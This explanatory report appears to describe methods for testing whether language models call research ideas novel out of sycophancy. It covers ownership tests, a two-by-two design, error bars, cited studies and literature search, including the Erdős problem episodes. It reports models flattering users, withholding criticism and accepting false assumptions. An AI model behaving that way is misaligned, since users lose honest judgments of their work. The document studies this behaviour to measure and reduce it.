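P\*(X|E) = P(E|X) P(X) / [P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|not X) (1 − P(X))]

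The test compares this figure with what the model says in three situations. The neutral prompt contains the evidence but no opinion. The third-party prompt adds that a named person believes *X*, and the user prompt adds "I believe" *X*. The third-party version is included because any opinion may carry some information. If the model responds more strongly to the user's opinion than to a third party's, the difference looks like sycophancy.

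Here is how it would work for the hidden-goals test, with invented numbers. Let *X* be "nobody has published this test" and *E* be "a literature search found no match". The model gives *X* a probability of 0.30 before the search. It thinks an empty search 95% likely if the test is new, and 40% likely if it isn't, because searches miss things. Bayes' rule gives

P\*(X|E) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.565 ≈ 0.50

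Suppose asking the model directly yields probabilities of 0.55 in the neutral version, 0.60 when a third party believes the test is new, and 0.80 when the user does. Atwell and colleagues measure shifts in log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which avoids distortions when probabilities are very small.

| Version | Stated probability | Log odds | Shift from the row above | Distance from 0.50 |
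|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.55 | 0.20 | | 0.05 |
| Third party believes it | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| User believes it | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

Giving the model someone's opinion shifted its answer a little. Attributing that opinion to the user added a further shift nearly five times as large, and moved the answer further from the one that the model's own estimates support.

Atwell and colleagues tested models on questions about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and what different cultures find acceptable. All six models for which they report results showed an extra shift toward the user, though its size varied greatly.

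| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

A shift of 1.163 would move an estimate from 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.069 would move it to 52%. GPT-4o mini's estimates shifted a good deal, but about four fifths of the shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion. Without the third-party version, comparing the neutral and user versions would have made all of the shift look like sycophancy.

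Even with no opinions in the prompt, the models' stated probabilities differed from their own Bayesian answers by about 0.3 on average, so one set of answers about one idea proves little. Sycophancy also sometimes reduced the error by pushing a model in the right direction when it had responded too weakly to the evidence. Similarly, a model that flatters its user by calling an idea new will be right if the idea is new.

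Atwell and colleagues also do not calculate how much a user's opinion should count. They use a third party as a substitute for that calculation, which is fair only if the user knows no more than the third party does. The calculation matters a lot for novelty because nearly everyone who asks thinks their idea is new, so the belief alone is weak evidence. If inventors say "I believe it's new" 90% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, hearing it should raise the model's probability that the idea is new from 0.50 to only about 0.53.

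But suppose the researcher says "I spent a month looking and found nothing", and that such a search, independent of the earlier one, would find a precursor three times in four if one existed. The probability should then rise to about 0.80, so an answer of 0.80 is correct after this remark, although it was unjustified after the first.

Models may also give too much weight to claims from any source, not only from their users. Shapira and colleagues attributed the same false answer to different sources. All four models followed it more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than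 when it came from a neutral third party, so the user did have some special influence.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models try to please whoever reads the reply. But in both cases they also told the models that their score depended only on being correct, which may have discouraged any attempt to please.

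Shapira and colleagues also found that removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources. This seems to conflict with the finding that sycophantic and genuine agreement have different directions inside a model. The two results are probably compatible, because genuine agreement in the experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues meant repeating a claim that the model already knew to be true, whereas the experiments by Shapira and colleagues required the model to accept corrections.

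If the verdict changes after a researcher states an opinion, the model may have made a reasonable inference, given too much weight to an unsupported claim, or favoured the user. Changing who the idea is attributed to helps to narrow down the explanation.

### The ownership test

The ownership test presents one idea as the user's own, as a stranger's, as a rival's and as one that the user doubts. Nothing else changes. For the hidden-goals test, the opening lines might be:

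| Version | Opening line |
|---|---|
| Own | "I have had the following idea." |
| Stranger's | "Somebody I don't know has had the following idea." |
| Rival's | "A group that competes with mine has had the following idea." |
| Doubted | "Somebody I don't know has had the following idea. I doubt that it is new." |

The same description of the idea follows each line, then the same request, such as to score the idea on the five-point rubric and name the closest earlier work. As in the knowledge check, each version needs a fresh session and several runs. The stranger's version is the baseline for the other three.

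If the researcher's own idea scores higher than the stranger's, the model is favouring its user's work. This is closer to praise than to agreement, because the user gives no opinion about novelty in that version. If the doubted idea scores lower, the model is agreeing with the user, since the stated doubt is the only change. If a rival's idea scores lower than a stranger's, the model has sided with the user without being asked to.

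If the scores are high in every version, flattery of the user is unlikely to explain the verdict, and missing knowledge or a judging error becomes more likely. But the model may be generous about everybody's ideas, which the test would not detect because it measures only differences between versions.

Careless wording can give the model real evidence about whether the idea is new. "I found this idea on a forum" and "A rival group has just published this" both imply that the idea is already public, so a lower score would be correct. Saying that the stranger is a student or a professor introduces a guess about competence. The description of the idea should also not claim that it is new, because a phrase like "a novel approach" could influence the scores for all four versions. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) uses a list of 282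 three-word phrases that signal such claims.

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv found no study that varies who owns an idea and records the novelty score. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of feedback. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of "I wrote" with "I did not write" has the closest design, but it used chatbots from 2023 and asked for general comments.

More recently, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first judged each post as an account of an unnamed narrator's actions, then received the same post as a message from their user. The researchers checked GPT-4.1's labels against human labels on a sample, then used it to label every response by whether it implied that the person had acted wrongly.

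When the models addressed the person directly, they often dropped criticism they had made of the narrator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical judgments, GPT-5 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 46.3%. Changes in the other direction were much rarer, at 3.5% for GPT-5 and 4.0% for Llama, so random variation doesn't explain the pattern.

The prompts differed in more than ownership, however. The first asked for an evaluation, while the second contained only the post, so some models may have left out the criticism because nobody had asked for a judgment. The ownership test always asks for a score, so Li, Menon and colleagues' figures probably overstate how much a change of owner alone would affect a novelty score. Their results still suggest looking for omissions, because a model that hesitates to tell its user "you were wrong" may also hesitate to say "somebody has done this", and may leave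 out the precursor rather than deny that it exists.

### What strengthens the effect

How the user asks appears to affect how sycophantic a model is. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which models were significantly more likely to be sycophantic when a view was presented as conversational feedback than when they were given the task of evaluating it. "Score this idea from 1 to 5" should therefore be safer than "I've been playing with this idea". Asking for an opinion is not enough to make an exchange evaluative. In *Sycophantic Praise*, adding "What do you think?" to a user's message raised the rate of excessive praise in all four models, for example from 10.0% to 13.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B, possibly because the question suggests that the user wants reassurance.

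Studies disagree on whether the grammar of a prompt affects sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were substantially more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. Choi and colleagues rewrote 300 requests for relationship advice as statements, questions, commands and conditionals, and found no systematic difference between them. Whether the request presupposed that the user was in the right mattered more. Their automatic scores often differed widely from human ones, so this is weak evidence against an effect of grammar. It does suggest that rephrasing "This is new" as "Isn't this new?" does not make sycophancy less likely.

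*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion was enough to produce sycophancy, while the user's stated level of expertise had a negligible effect. Shapira and colleagues, however, found that credible outside sources strongly influenced the newer models they tested. A researcher's credentials may therefore affect a model's verdict less than a statement that an expert agrees with the researcher.

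Information about the user's emotions can add to the effect. Li, Menon and colleagues told the models, either in the system prompt or in an earlier message, that the user had recently been feeling an emotion such as sadness, loneliness, distress or happiness. Most models then withheld more criticism, especially from lonely or distressed users. On the Reddit conflicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld criticism 17 to 25 percentage points more often. Often the models gave no definite opinion rather than openly siding with the user. Someone who mentions that their last paper was rejected and that they badly need this one to work may get an answer that praises the question but gives no verdict.

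Background information about the user has a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to invite agreement with a particular imaginary user. Placing a profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different imaginary user, while long passages of analytical text without a persona lowered it slightly. Length alone is therefore probably not the problem. It is worse to ask about novelty in a long chat where the researcher has explained who they are and what they hope for than after a long technical document.

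### Whether these studies measure flattery

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that sycophancy research has never measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic responses, even though sycophancy means currying favour with a person who might feel flattered. They reviewed the common methods, which include giving the model a user with a stated identity, asking "Are you sure?", planting misleading words in a question and having a second model grade the answers. The only study they reviewed that used human raters asked them about overall performance.

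They also argue that the methods count other behaviour as sycophancy. A model that abandons a correct answer after "Are you sure?" may just be unstable, and one that adapts to a user's stated identity may be personalising its answer as intended. Where no people are involved, they recommend plainer terms such as "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment".

The criticism of the word is fair, and the finding that models respond much the same way to a private grader strengthens it, but it does little to weaken the ownership test. If a model gives the hidden-goals test a 4 when the researcher claims it and a 2 when a stranger does, at least one of the scores is wrong, whether or not the researcher feels flattered. The ownership test compares scores and doesn't depend on what the model was trying to do.

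The objection is stronger against measures of praise, because whether a compliment is excessive depends on how people take it. Later work on praise has begun to address this, for example by asking the two schoolteachers for their judgments. But the teachers were reading conversations about other people's ideas, and nobody measured what the recipients of the praise came to believe.

This gap matters for false novelty claims. A model may call the hidden-goals test "a fresh perspective on an active area". An experienced reviewer would probably read this as a polite way of saying that others have worked on it, but a first-time author may read it as confirmation that the idea is new. An LLM judge that labels the sentence neutral would not record a problem.

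## Separating the causes in one experiment

If a score changes in the ownership test, the user's stake affected the verdict. The test doesn't show how often the model would have been wrong anyway because it didn't know about the earlier work or misjudged it. Sycophancy researchers face the same difficulty when a model repeats a user's false belief, since the model may be going along with the user or may believe it too.

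### Ignorance or sycophancy?

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) examine this distinction in the "Ignorance or Sycophancy?" section of *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. They gave 17 models 200 questions that each contained a false assumption. (An example in their prompts asks how a watermelon soaks up alcohol, though it doesn't absorb liquid the way a sponge does.) GPT-4o labelled each reply by whether it corrected the assumption. When a model's first reply didn't correct an assumption, the team asked that model directly whether the assumption was true or false.

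The models correctly answered "false" 51% to 75% of the time. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge to reject the assumptions and had accepted them out of sycophancy.

Each percentage describes one model, and it is a share of the assumptions that this model had missed. It is not a share of all 200 questions, so it doesn't measure how often the model is sycophantic. It also needs comparing with guesswork, because a model that knows nothing will get half of a set of true-or-false questions right. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest evenly, its score is

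score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

A score of 51% then means that the model had the knowledge to answer 2% of the questions, and a score of 75% means that it had the knowledge to answer 50%. By this estimate, a lack of knowledge explains at least half of the missed assumptions for every model.

The models may not have guessed evenly between "true" and "false", though. Every assumption was false, so a model that tends to answer "false" when asked to check a statement would score well without knowing anything. Including some true assumptions would have exposed this bias, but Hong and colleagues describe no such control.

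A model that knew the answer may still have missed the assumption for a reason other than sycophancy. The original question was about something else, and the model may not have checked what the question assumed. GPT-4o also made some labelling mistakes, so some of the "missed" assumptions may have been corrections that it overlooked. In a check on one model's replies, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 81% of the time (a kappa of 0.63).

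Another of the team's results fits ignorance or inattention better than sycophancy. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinions and trust their own knowledge made no clear difference to how long they resisted the false assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the instruction was about comments on the question, while the false assumptions were in the question itself.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports a test in which two models chose between a false assumption and its correction, shown in random order, for 6,914 examples. Both models picked the correction more than 98% of the time, and more than 95% of the time even for conversations in which they had immediately accepted the assumption. Missing knowledge therefore explains very little of that acceptance. The two causes are probably harder to separate for novelty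 claims, because models do know little about rarely cited work.

### The two-by-two design

Both studies tested the model's knowledge after the error. An experimenter can instead change what the model has in front of it and who the idea belongs to, and count how many errors disappear. With two settings for each, there are four versions of the prompt:

| | Neutral prompt | User's own idea |
|---|---|---|
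| Nothing supplied | "Here is a research idea." | "I have had the following idea." |
| Earlier work supplied | The same, followed by the closest precursor | The same, followed by the closest precursor |

Every version ends with the same request, word for word, for a verdict of "new" or "not new", because small changes in wording can affect the verdict more than the causes under study do. When Sternlicht and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two ideas was novel, removing a sentence about what reviewers had thought changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs.

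The experiments mostly changed one feature of the set-up at a time, because testing every combination would have cost too much (they already cost about $15,000). That approach cannot show whether the effect of flattery depends on what the model knows, so the design here needs all four versions.

The experiment uses ideas known to be old, each with an earlier paper that contains the whole idea. Disguised versions of published papers, like those that Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write, would work. The experiment also needs a control set of new ideas, because a model that calls every idea old would make no errors on the old ones. For each new idea, the experimenter supplies the most similar earlier paper that doesn't contain it.

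Sternlicht and colleagues show one way to find new ideas. They took papers accepted at ICLR 2026 that ranked in the top tenth of their area, and kept those whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The ideas must be newer than the tested model's training data, as these were for the judge models. The team also removed experimental results from the abstracts, because results could have revealed that a paper was finished work. The old ideas need the same treatment, or the model may be responding to a difference in style.

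Suppose the experiment uses 100 old ideas and 100 new ones, with these results. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Old ideas called new | New ideas called new |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, nothing supplied | 60 | 90 |
| Neutral prompt, earlier work supplied | 25 | 70 |
| User's own idea, nothing supplied | 75 | 95 |
| User's own idea, earlier work supplied | 45 | 85 |

For the old ideas, supplying the earlier work removes 35 points of error under the neutral prompt and 30 points when the idea is presented as the user's own. The model made these errors because it had no earlier work to compare with. Presenting the idea as the user's own adds 15 points of error without the earlier work and 20 points with it. The 25 points of error that remain under the neutral prompt with the earlier work supplied are errors of judgment.

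In the control set, the supplied papers also cut the number of new ideas that the model called new, from 90 to 70 under the neutral prompt. The gap between new and old ideas still widened from 30 points to 45, so the model got better at telling them apart, but part of the 35-point drop in old ideas called new came from rejecting more ideas of both kinds. If both counts had fallen by 35, the model would have rejected more ideas without getting better at telling new from old.

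This can happen with real judges. Sternlicht and colleagues looked at ten cases in which supplying abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, a judge had agreed with the reviewers that combining two concepts was novel. After seeing one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients.

With papers in view, ownership adds 20 points for old ideas and 15 for new ones, so the gap between them narrows only from 45 to 40. In this example, the model judges its user's ideas more favorably in general but becomes only slightly worse at telling old ideas from new ones.

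### Which differences could be chance

Another 100 old ideas would give somewhat different counts. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies for this reason. For a share *p* of *n* yes-or-no answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The error rate of 25 in 100 therefore has a standard error of 4.3 points. The standard error of the difference between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For the 35-point drop, it is 6.5 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

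The effect of ownership is 5 points larger with the precursor in view than without it (20 − 15). Statisticians call this kind of difference an interaction. It might suggest that users' wishes matter more once a model has something unwelcome to report. But it depends on all four counts, each with its own uncertainty:

SE = √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 100] ≈ 0.093

The 5-point estimate has a standard error of about 9 points and a 95% confidence interval from −13 to 23. It is too imprecise to tell whether ownership matters much more, much less, or just as much when the model can see the precursor.

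The same 100 ideas appear in every version, but this calculation treats the four counts as if they came from four different sets of ideas. Some ideas are easier to mistake for new than others, and comparing each idea with itself across versions removes that variation. Miller recommends such paired comparisons whenever two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to one model answering two versions of a prompt.

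Suppose that with the precursor in view, ownership changes 20 verdicts from "not new" to "new" and none the other way. The paired standard error of the 20-point effect is 4.0 points, compared with 6.6 for separate groups. Suppose also that for 15 ideas, ownership changes the verdict only when the precursor is in view, and for 10 ideas, only when it isn't. For the other 75, it changes both verdicts or neither. The standard error of the interaction then falls from 9.3 to 5.0 points, and its interval is −5 to 15. In real data some verdicts would also move the other way, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

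Pairing helps, but 100 ideas are still too few to detect a 5-point interaction. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 780 ideas with pairing, or about 2,700 per version without it, by the usual approximation. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a function for this kind of calculation. An experimenter who only wants to know whether flattery or missing knowledge causes more false novelty claims needs far fewer ideas.

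Running each prompt several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. The gain is limited because repeated runs don't add new questions. Ten runs on each of 100 ideas, or ten rewordings of each of 100 precursors, are not equivalent to 1,000 separate items. Treating related results as independent makes the findings look more certain than they are. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that this mistake understated the standard error by a factor of three.

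*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with rewordings by keeping all versions of a question together when estimating uncertainty. It also includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. In this experiment, the experimenter would run one version of the prompt twice. If 12 of the 100 verdicts change between identical runs, then 12 changed verdicts between different versions are no evidence of an effect.

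### What else could produce the differences

Supplying a paper gives the model the paper's content, but it also hints that the paper is relevant, since few people attach one to a question about novelty unless they suspect that it is. A model could respond to this hint without comparing the paper with the idea. To measure the effect, the experimenter can add versions in which the model receives a placebo, a paper of similar length from the same field that doesn't contain the idea. If the placebo cuts the error rate under the neutral prompt from 60% to 50%, and the precursor cuts it to 25%, then about 10 of the 35 points come from receiving a paper at all.

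Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, used a similar test on RAG-Novelty, a system in which a language model scores a paper after reading about related work. On 200 conference papers, its scores correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai instead gave the system the related work of a randomly chosen other paper, the correlation was 0.68. The scores evidently depended on the paper's own title and abstract and hardly at all on the related work.

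How the model receives the paper may matter too. Shapira and colleagues found that models were especially likely to adopt a wrong answer presented as the output of a lookup tool. For most models, a user's report that the tool had returned the answer had nearly the same effect. The precursor, the placebo and the control papers should therefore all be given in the same form, such as plain text pasted below the idea.

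A model in the "nothing supplied" condition still has what it learned in training. Liu and Zhai note that they could control which papers a model retrieved but could not remove this knowledge. The 35 points measure what the precursor's text adds to what the model already knows. They include ideas whose precursor the model knew but did not recall, so an experimenter also needs the knowledge check to separate these cases.

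A statement of ownership may carry information, as Atwell and colleagues argued about users' opinions. A model with nothing else to go on might reasonably treat "I have had the following idea" as slight evidence that the idea is not yet public. This could justify part of the 15-point effect in the versions with nothing supplied. The 20-point effect with the precursor supplied is much harder to justify, because the precursor contains the idea no matter who is asking, so it is better evidence of flattery. However, the model might take the user for the author of the supplied paper, so every version should say that other people wrote it.

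The ownership line should also avoid "we" and "our". Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 openly available models, with and without a user's opinion. Phrasing a wrong opinion as shared with the model ("We think the answer is…") cut accuracy to 28%, 29 points lower than with no opinion. They caution that "we" may change the task, because the model might respond as if it were continuing a story in which it already holds the opinion.

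### Why the shares need not add up

Missing knowledge and flattery can work together to cause false novelty claims, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge has less basis for disagreeing with its user. The experiment therefore may not show what share of these claims each one causes.

Seo and colleagues found signs of this. They graded each question's difficulty by how many of three reference models could answer it. The tested models most often switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one on questions that none of the reference models could answer. On those questions, being given an opinion also made the tested models more confident in whatever answer they then gave, but it barely affected their confidence on the easiest questions.

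The invented example shows what this does to the shares. The model wrongly calls 75 of the 100 old ideas new when the user claims them and supplies nothing. The same assumptions as in the paired calculation, with ownership never turning a "new" into a "not new" and supplying the precursor never doing the reverse, divide the 75 as follows:

| What corrects the verdict | Old ideas |
|---|---|
| Only supplying the earlier work | 20 |
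| Only the neutral prompt | 5 |
| Either one alone | 10 |
| Both together, but neither alone | 15 |
| Nothing, even both together | 25 |

Supplying the work alone corrects 30 verdicts, the neutral prompt alone corrects 15, and the two together correct 50. The separate effects add up to 45 rather than 50. Either remedy alone corrects 10 of the ideas, which the sum counts twice, and another 15 need both remedies, so the sum leaves them out.

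The shares also depend on the order of the remedies. If the experimenter supplies the work first, missing knowledge accounts for 30 errors and flattery for the next 20. If the neutral prompt comes first, flattery accounts for 15 and missing knowledge for 35. Both attributions are correct, so it is better to report all four counts than a single percentage for each cause.

The 25 remaining errors may not all have the same cause. Some may be mistakes in the test set, where the precursor doesn't quite contain the idea. Others may reflect a general tendency not to reject ideas. Schopf and Färber found that models avoid calling an idea completely lacking in novelty, and *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports a bias towards medium scores even when a model's own reasoning supports a different score.

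### The short version for one idea

A researcher with one idea and one suspected precursor can use the same four versions. For the hidden-goals test, the researcher would ask about the idea neutrally and as their own, each time with and without the text of the LessWrong post. As in the knowledge check, each question goes in a fresh session with web search and memory turned off.

Each version of the prompt needs several runs. If the model calls a borderline idea new half the time whatever the prompt, single answers to two versions will differ half the time. With five runs of each, getting five "new" answers from one version and five "not new" from the other would happen by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. Getting four "new" answers from one version and two from the other is common by chance, so it is weak evidence that the versions differ.

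The table lists the most informative patterns. "New" and "not new" are the answers that the model gives in all or nearly all runs.

| Neutral, no post | Neutral, with post | Own idea, no post | Own idea, with post | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Not new | New | Not new | Missing knowledge | Accept the correction, and search for earlier work before asking about the next idea |
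| Not new | Not new | New | New | Flattery | Use neutral prompts, and ask again about other ideas that the model has praised |
| Not new | Not new | New | Not new | Flattery, when the model has nothing to contradict the user | Either remedy works here, but use both next time |
| New | Not new | New | New | Missing knowledge and flattery together | Supply the post and ask neutrally, since neither is enough alone |
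| New | New | New | New | A judging error, or a post that doesn't contain the idea | Compare the post with the idea by hand |
| Not new | New | New | New | A judging error that the post brought on | Compare by hand, and don't trust the later verdict because it cites a source |
| Not new | Not new | Not new | Not new | Something else in the original conversation, or chance | Ask the original question again in a fresh session, then add back the earlier messages |
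| Answers vary within a version | | | | A borderline idea or an unstable model | Treat it as no verdict, and read the post |

The sixth pattern looks odd, but Sternlicht and colleagues saw something similar. A judge correctly described one idea as a broad combination of known components, then decided that it appeared novel after reading abstracts of related work, which gave the judge something to contrast the idea with.

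A single researcher can't build a control set, but can rerun the neutral version with an unrelated paper from the same field in place of the post. If the output is still "not new", the same answer with the post attached is weak evidence that the model found the overlap.

When the pattern points to flattery, hiding who had the idea is safer than ordering the model not to flatter. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned models against sycophancy. The models then adopted fewer of the user's suggestions, but also fewer from sources that the prompt described as reliable, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models). Such an order may make the model rate the idea less highly, but also make it less likely to accept that the LessWrong post contained the idea first.

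## Searching for earlier work

A researcher has to find the LessWrong post before showing it to a model. Language models with search tools have become good at such searches and have found papers that specialists had overlooked. They also miss a good deal, and the more they miss, the less a researcher can trust a search that finds nothing.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the online database of Erdős problems. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 in the database looked too easy to still be open. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* that Sawhney used to search Google in such cases until he found a reference. This time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which gave him one. He then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on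 leave at OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

The first public account was accurate. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote that ten of the problems had been "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025).

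Bloom objected that this was badly misleading. On his site, "open" means that he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't seen. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted the mistake.

The search had worked, but people introduced the false novelty claim when they reported its result. Two ambiguous words made this easy. "Found" can mean working out a proof or locating a paper, and "open" can mean that nobody has solved a problem or that the keeper of a list doesn't know of a solution. A model that assumes "open" means nobody has solved the problem can make the same mistake without flattering its user.

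### Later finds

By 12 February 2026, AI tools had helped to move about 100 Erdős problems from "open" to "solved", mostly through literature search. Howlett takes this figure from a web page started by the mathematician Terence Tao. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counts 111 changes from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months before September 2025, some of which were also rediscoveries of old proofs. The rate of these changes rose from between five and six a month to about 25. AI was probably not the only reason, because Bloom added a comment section in August 2025 that drew many more people to the site. In August 2026 the database held 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, but the solved problems include both those settled by old papers and those with new proofs by people or AI.

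The solutions were hard to find because many of the problems are obscure. Solving one is rarely worth a journal article, other papers seldom cite the result, and the proof sometimes doesn't mention Erdős, so a search for "Erdős problem" would miss it. A forum post about testing AI systems is hard to find for similar reasons.

A model that can find an old solution may not look for it. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and his friend Liam Price were giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They had noticed that the model made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they prompted it to believe the problems were easier than they were. Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model had, on its own, solved an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later another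 user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper.

Barreto said he had fallen for this twice, and he asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. He had asked the model for a proof, and little in his prompts would have led it to mention that one already existed. Sawhney was trying to find out whether a solution had been published, and he got a reference.

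Barreto and Price then used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody has found an earlier solution to it. In a January 2026 post about it, Tao noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. He added that for most Erdős problems that AI had previously solved, a solution had later turned up in the literature.

The largest batch of claims so far is too recent to judge. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes them as the significant results from about 4,000 problems and says many have not been independently verified. The first reports name no manuscript whose result was already known, but one or two days is far too little time to check. In the Google DeepMind study of Erdős problems, the first version of the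 paper counted five solutions as seemingly new, and one of them later turned out not to be.

Corrections to the batch have so far concerned errors in the mathematics. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. This checking is good evidence that an argument is valid, but it doesn't test whether the argument is new.

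OpenAI had already announced ten mathematical advances in August 2026, one of which answered an old question about whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and some of his colleagues examined that result and found it less novel than it had first appeared because it combined ideas from existing papers, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* (2026), also published that month, criticized missing references and suggested that OpenAI may have been careless, or that its model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that OpenAI could no longer find the right papers to cite. OpenAI has said that it will improve citations in future releases, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results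 on major math problems* reports.

### Searching by keyword

Chatbots show little of how they search, so research systems with documented steps are a better guide to what can go wrong. In each round, the first version of AI Scientist had a model write keyword queries for Semantic Scholar.

Such queries can miss papers that use different wording and can also return too many. Shahid and colleagues point out that the model sometimes has to compare the idea with more than 100 papers, and that models often overlook instructions in such long prompts.

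Beel, Kan and Baumgart's independent evaluation found that AI Scientist had called micro-batching novel. Almost any search for that term would return papers about it, so the system probably failed in some other way. It may have searched in different words, overlooked the match, or reached no decision, in which case a default would have determined the result. Shahid and colleagues describe this default inconsistently. They say in one place that an undecided idea counts as novel, and in another that it counts as not novel, as happened to 18 of the 32 ideas in their own test.

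### Collecting broadly, then narrowing

Shahid and colleagues built a system called the Idea Novelty Checker to deal with the problem of vocabulary. It works in four steps.

1. *Collect.* A model writes search queries from the idea's keywords and from titles that a paper on the idea might have. The system also submits the whole idea to a Semantic Scholar service that looks for similar passages of about 500 words. If the researcher supplies some related papers, it adds others like them.
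2. *Filter.* Another program turns the idea and each paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, so that similar texts have similar lists. The system keeps the 100 papers whose embeddings are closest to the idea's.
3. *Re-rank.* A language model orders these papers by how well they match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match on everything come first, followed by those with the same application and purpose. The top ten go forward.
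4. *Judge.* A language model compares the idea with the ten papers and gives a verdict, guided by 15 examples that experts have labelled.

For the hidden-goals test, the third step matters most. A post that describes the same test under another name has the same purpose and mechanism, so it should rank high even if it shares few words with the researcher's description. But the collecting and filtering steps come first and depend more on wording, so they could miss the post.

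Shahid and colleagues report that their Idea Novelty Checker had about 13% higher agreement with experts than AI Researcher, a rival system. The comparison tests only the prompts, not the searching, because they gave both systems the same ten papers for each idea. The difference is also small, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 against 0.52 on 32 ideas and accuracy of 0.81 against 0.78, or one more correct verdict. The experts who labelled the test ideas had also labelled the 15 examples in the Idea Novelty Checker's prompt, which may have favoured it.

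In a separate experiment, Shahid and colleagues tested the search by removing parts of the system and counting how many of 58 ideas known to be old it still recognised as old.

| How the system chose its ten papers | Old ideas it recognised, out of 58 | Papers in common with the full system's ten |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52 | 10 |
| Re-ranking by general relevance instead of by facet | 8 | 7.97 |
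| Embedding filter, no re-ranking | 6 | 7.93 |
| Passage search only | 5 | 2.88 |
| Keyword search only | 3 | 1.17 |

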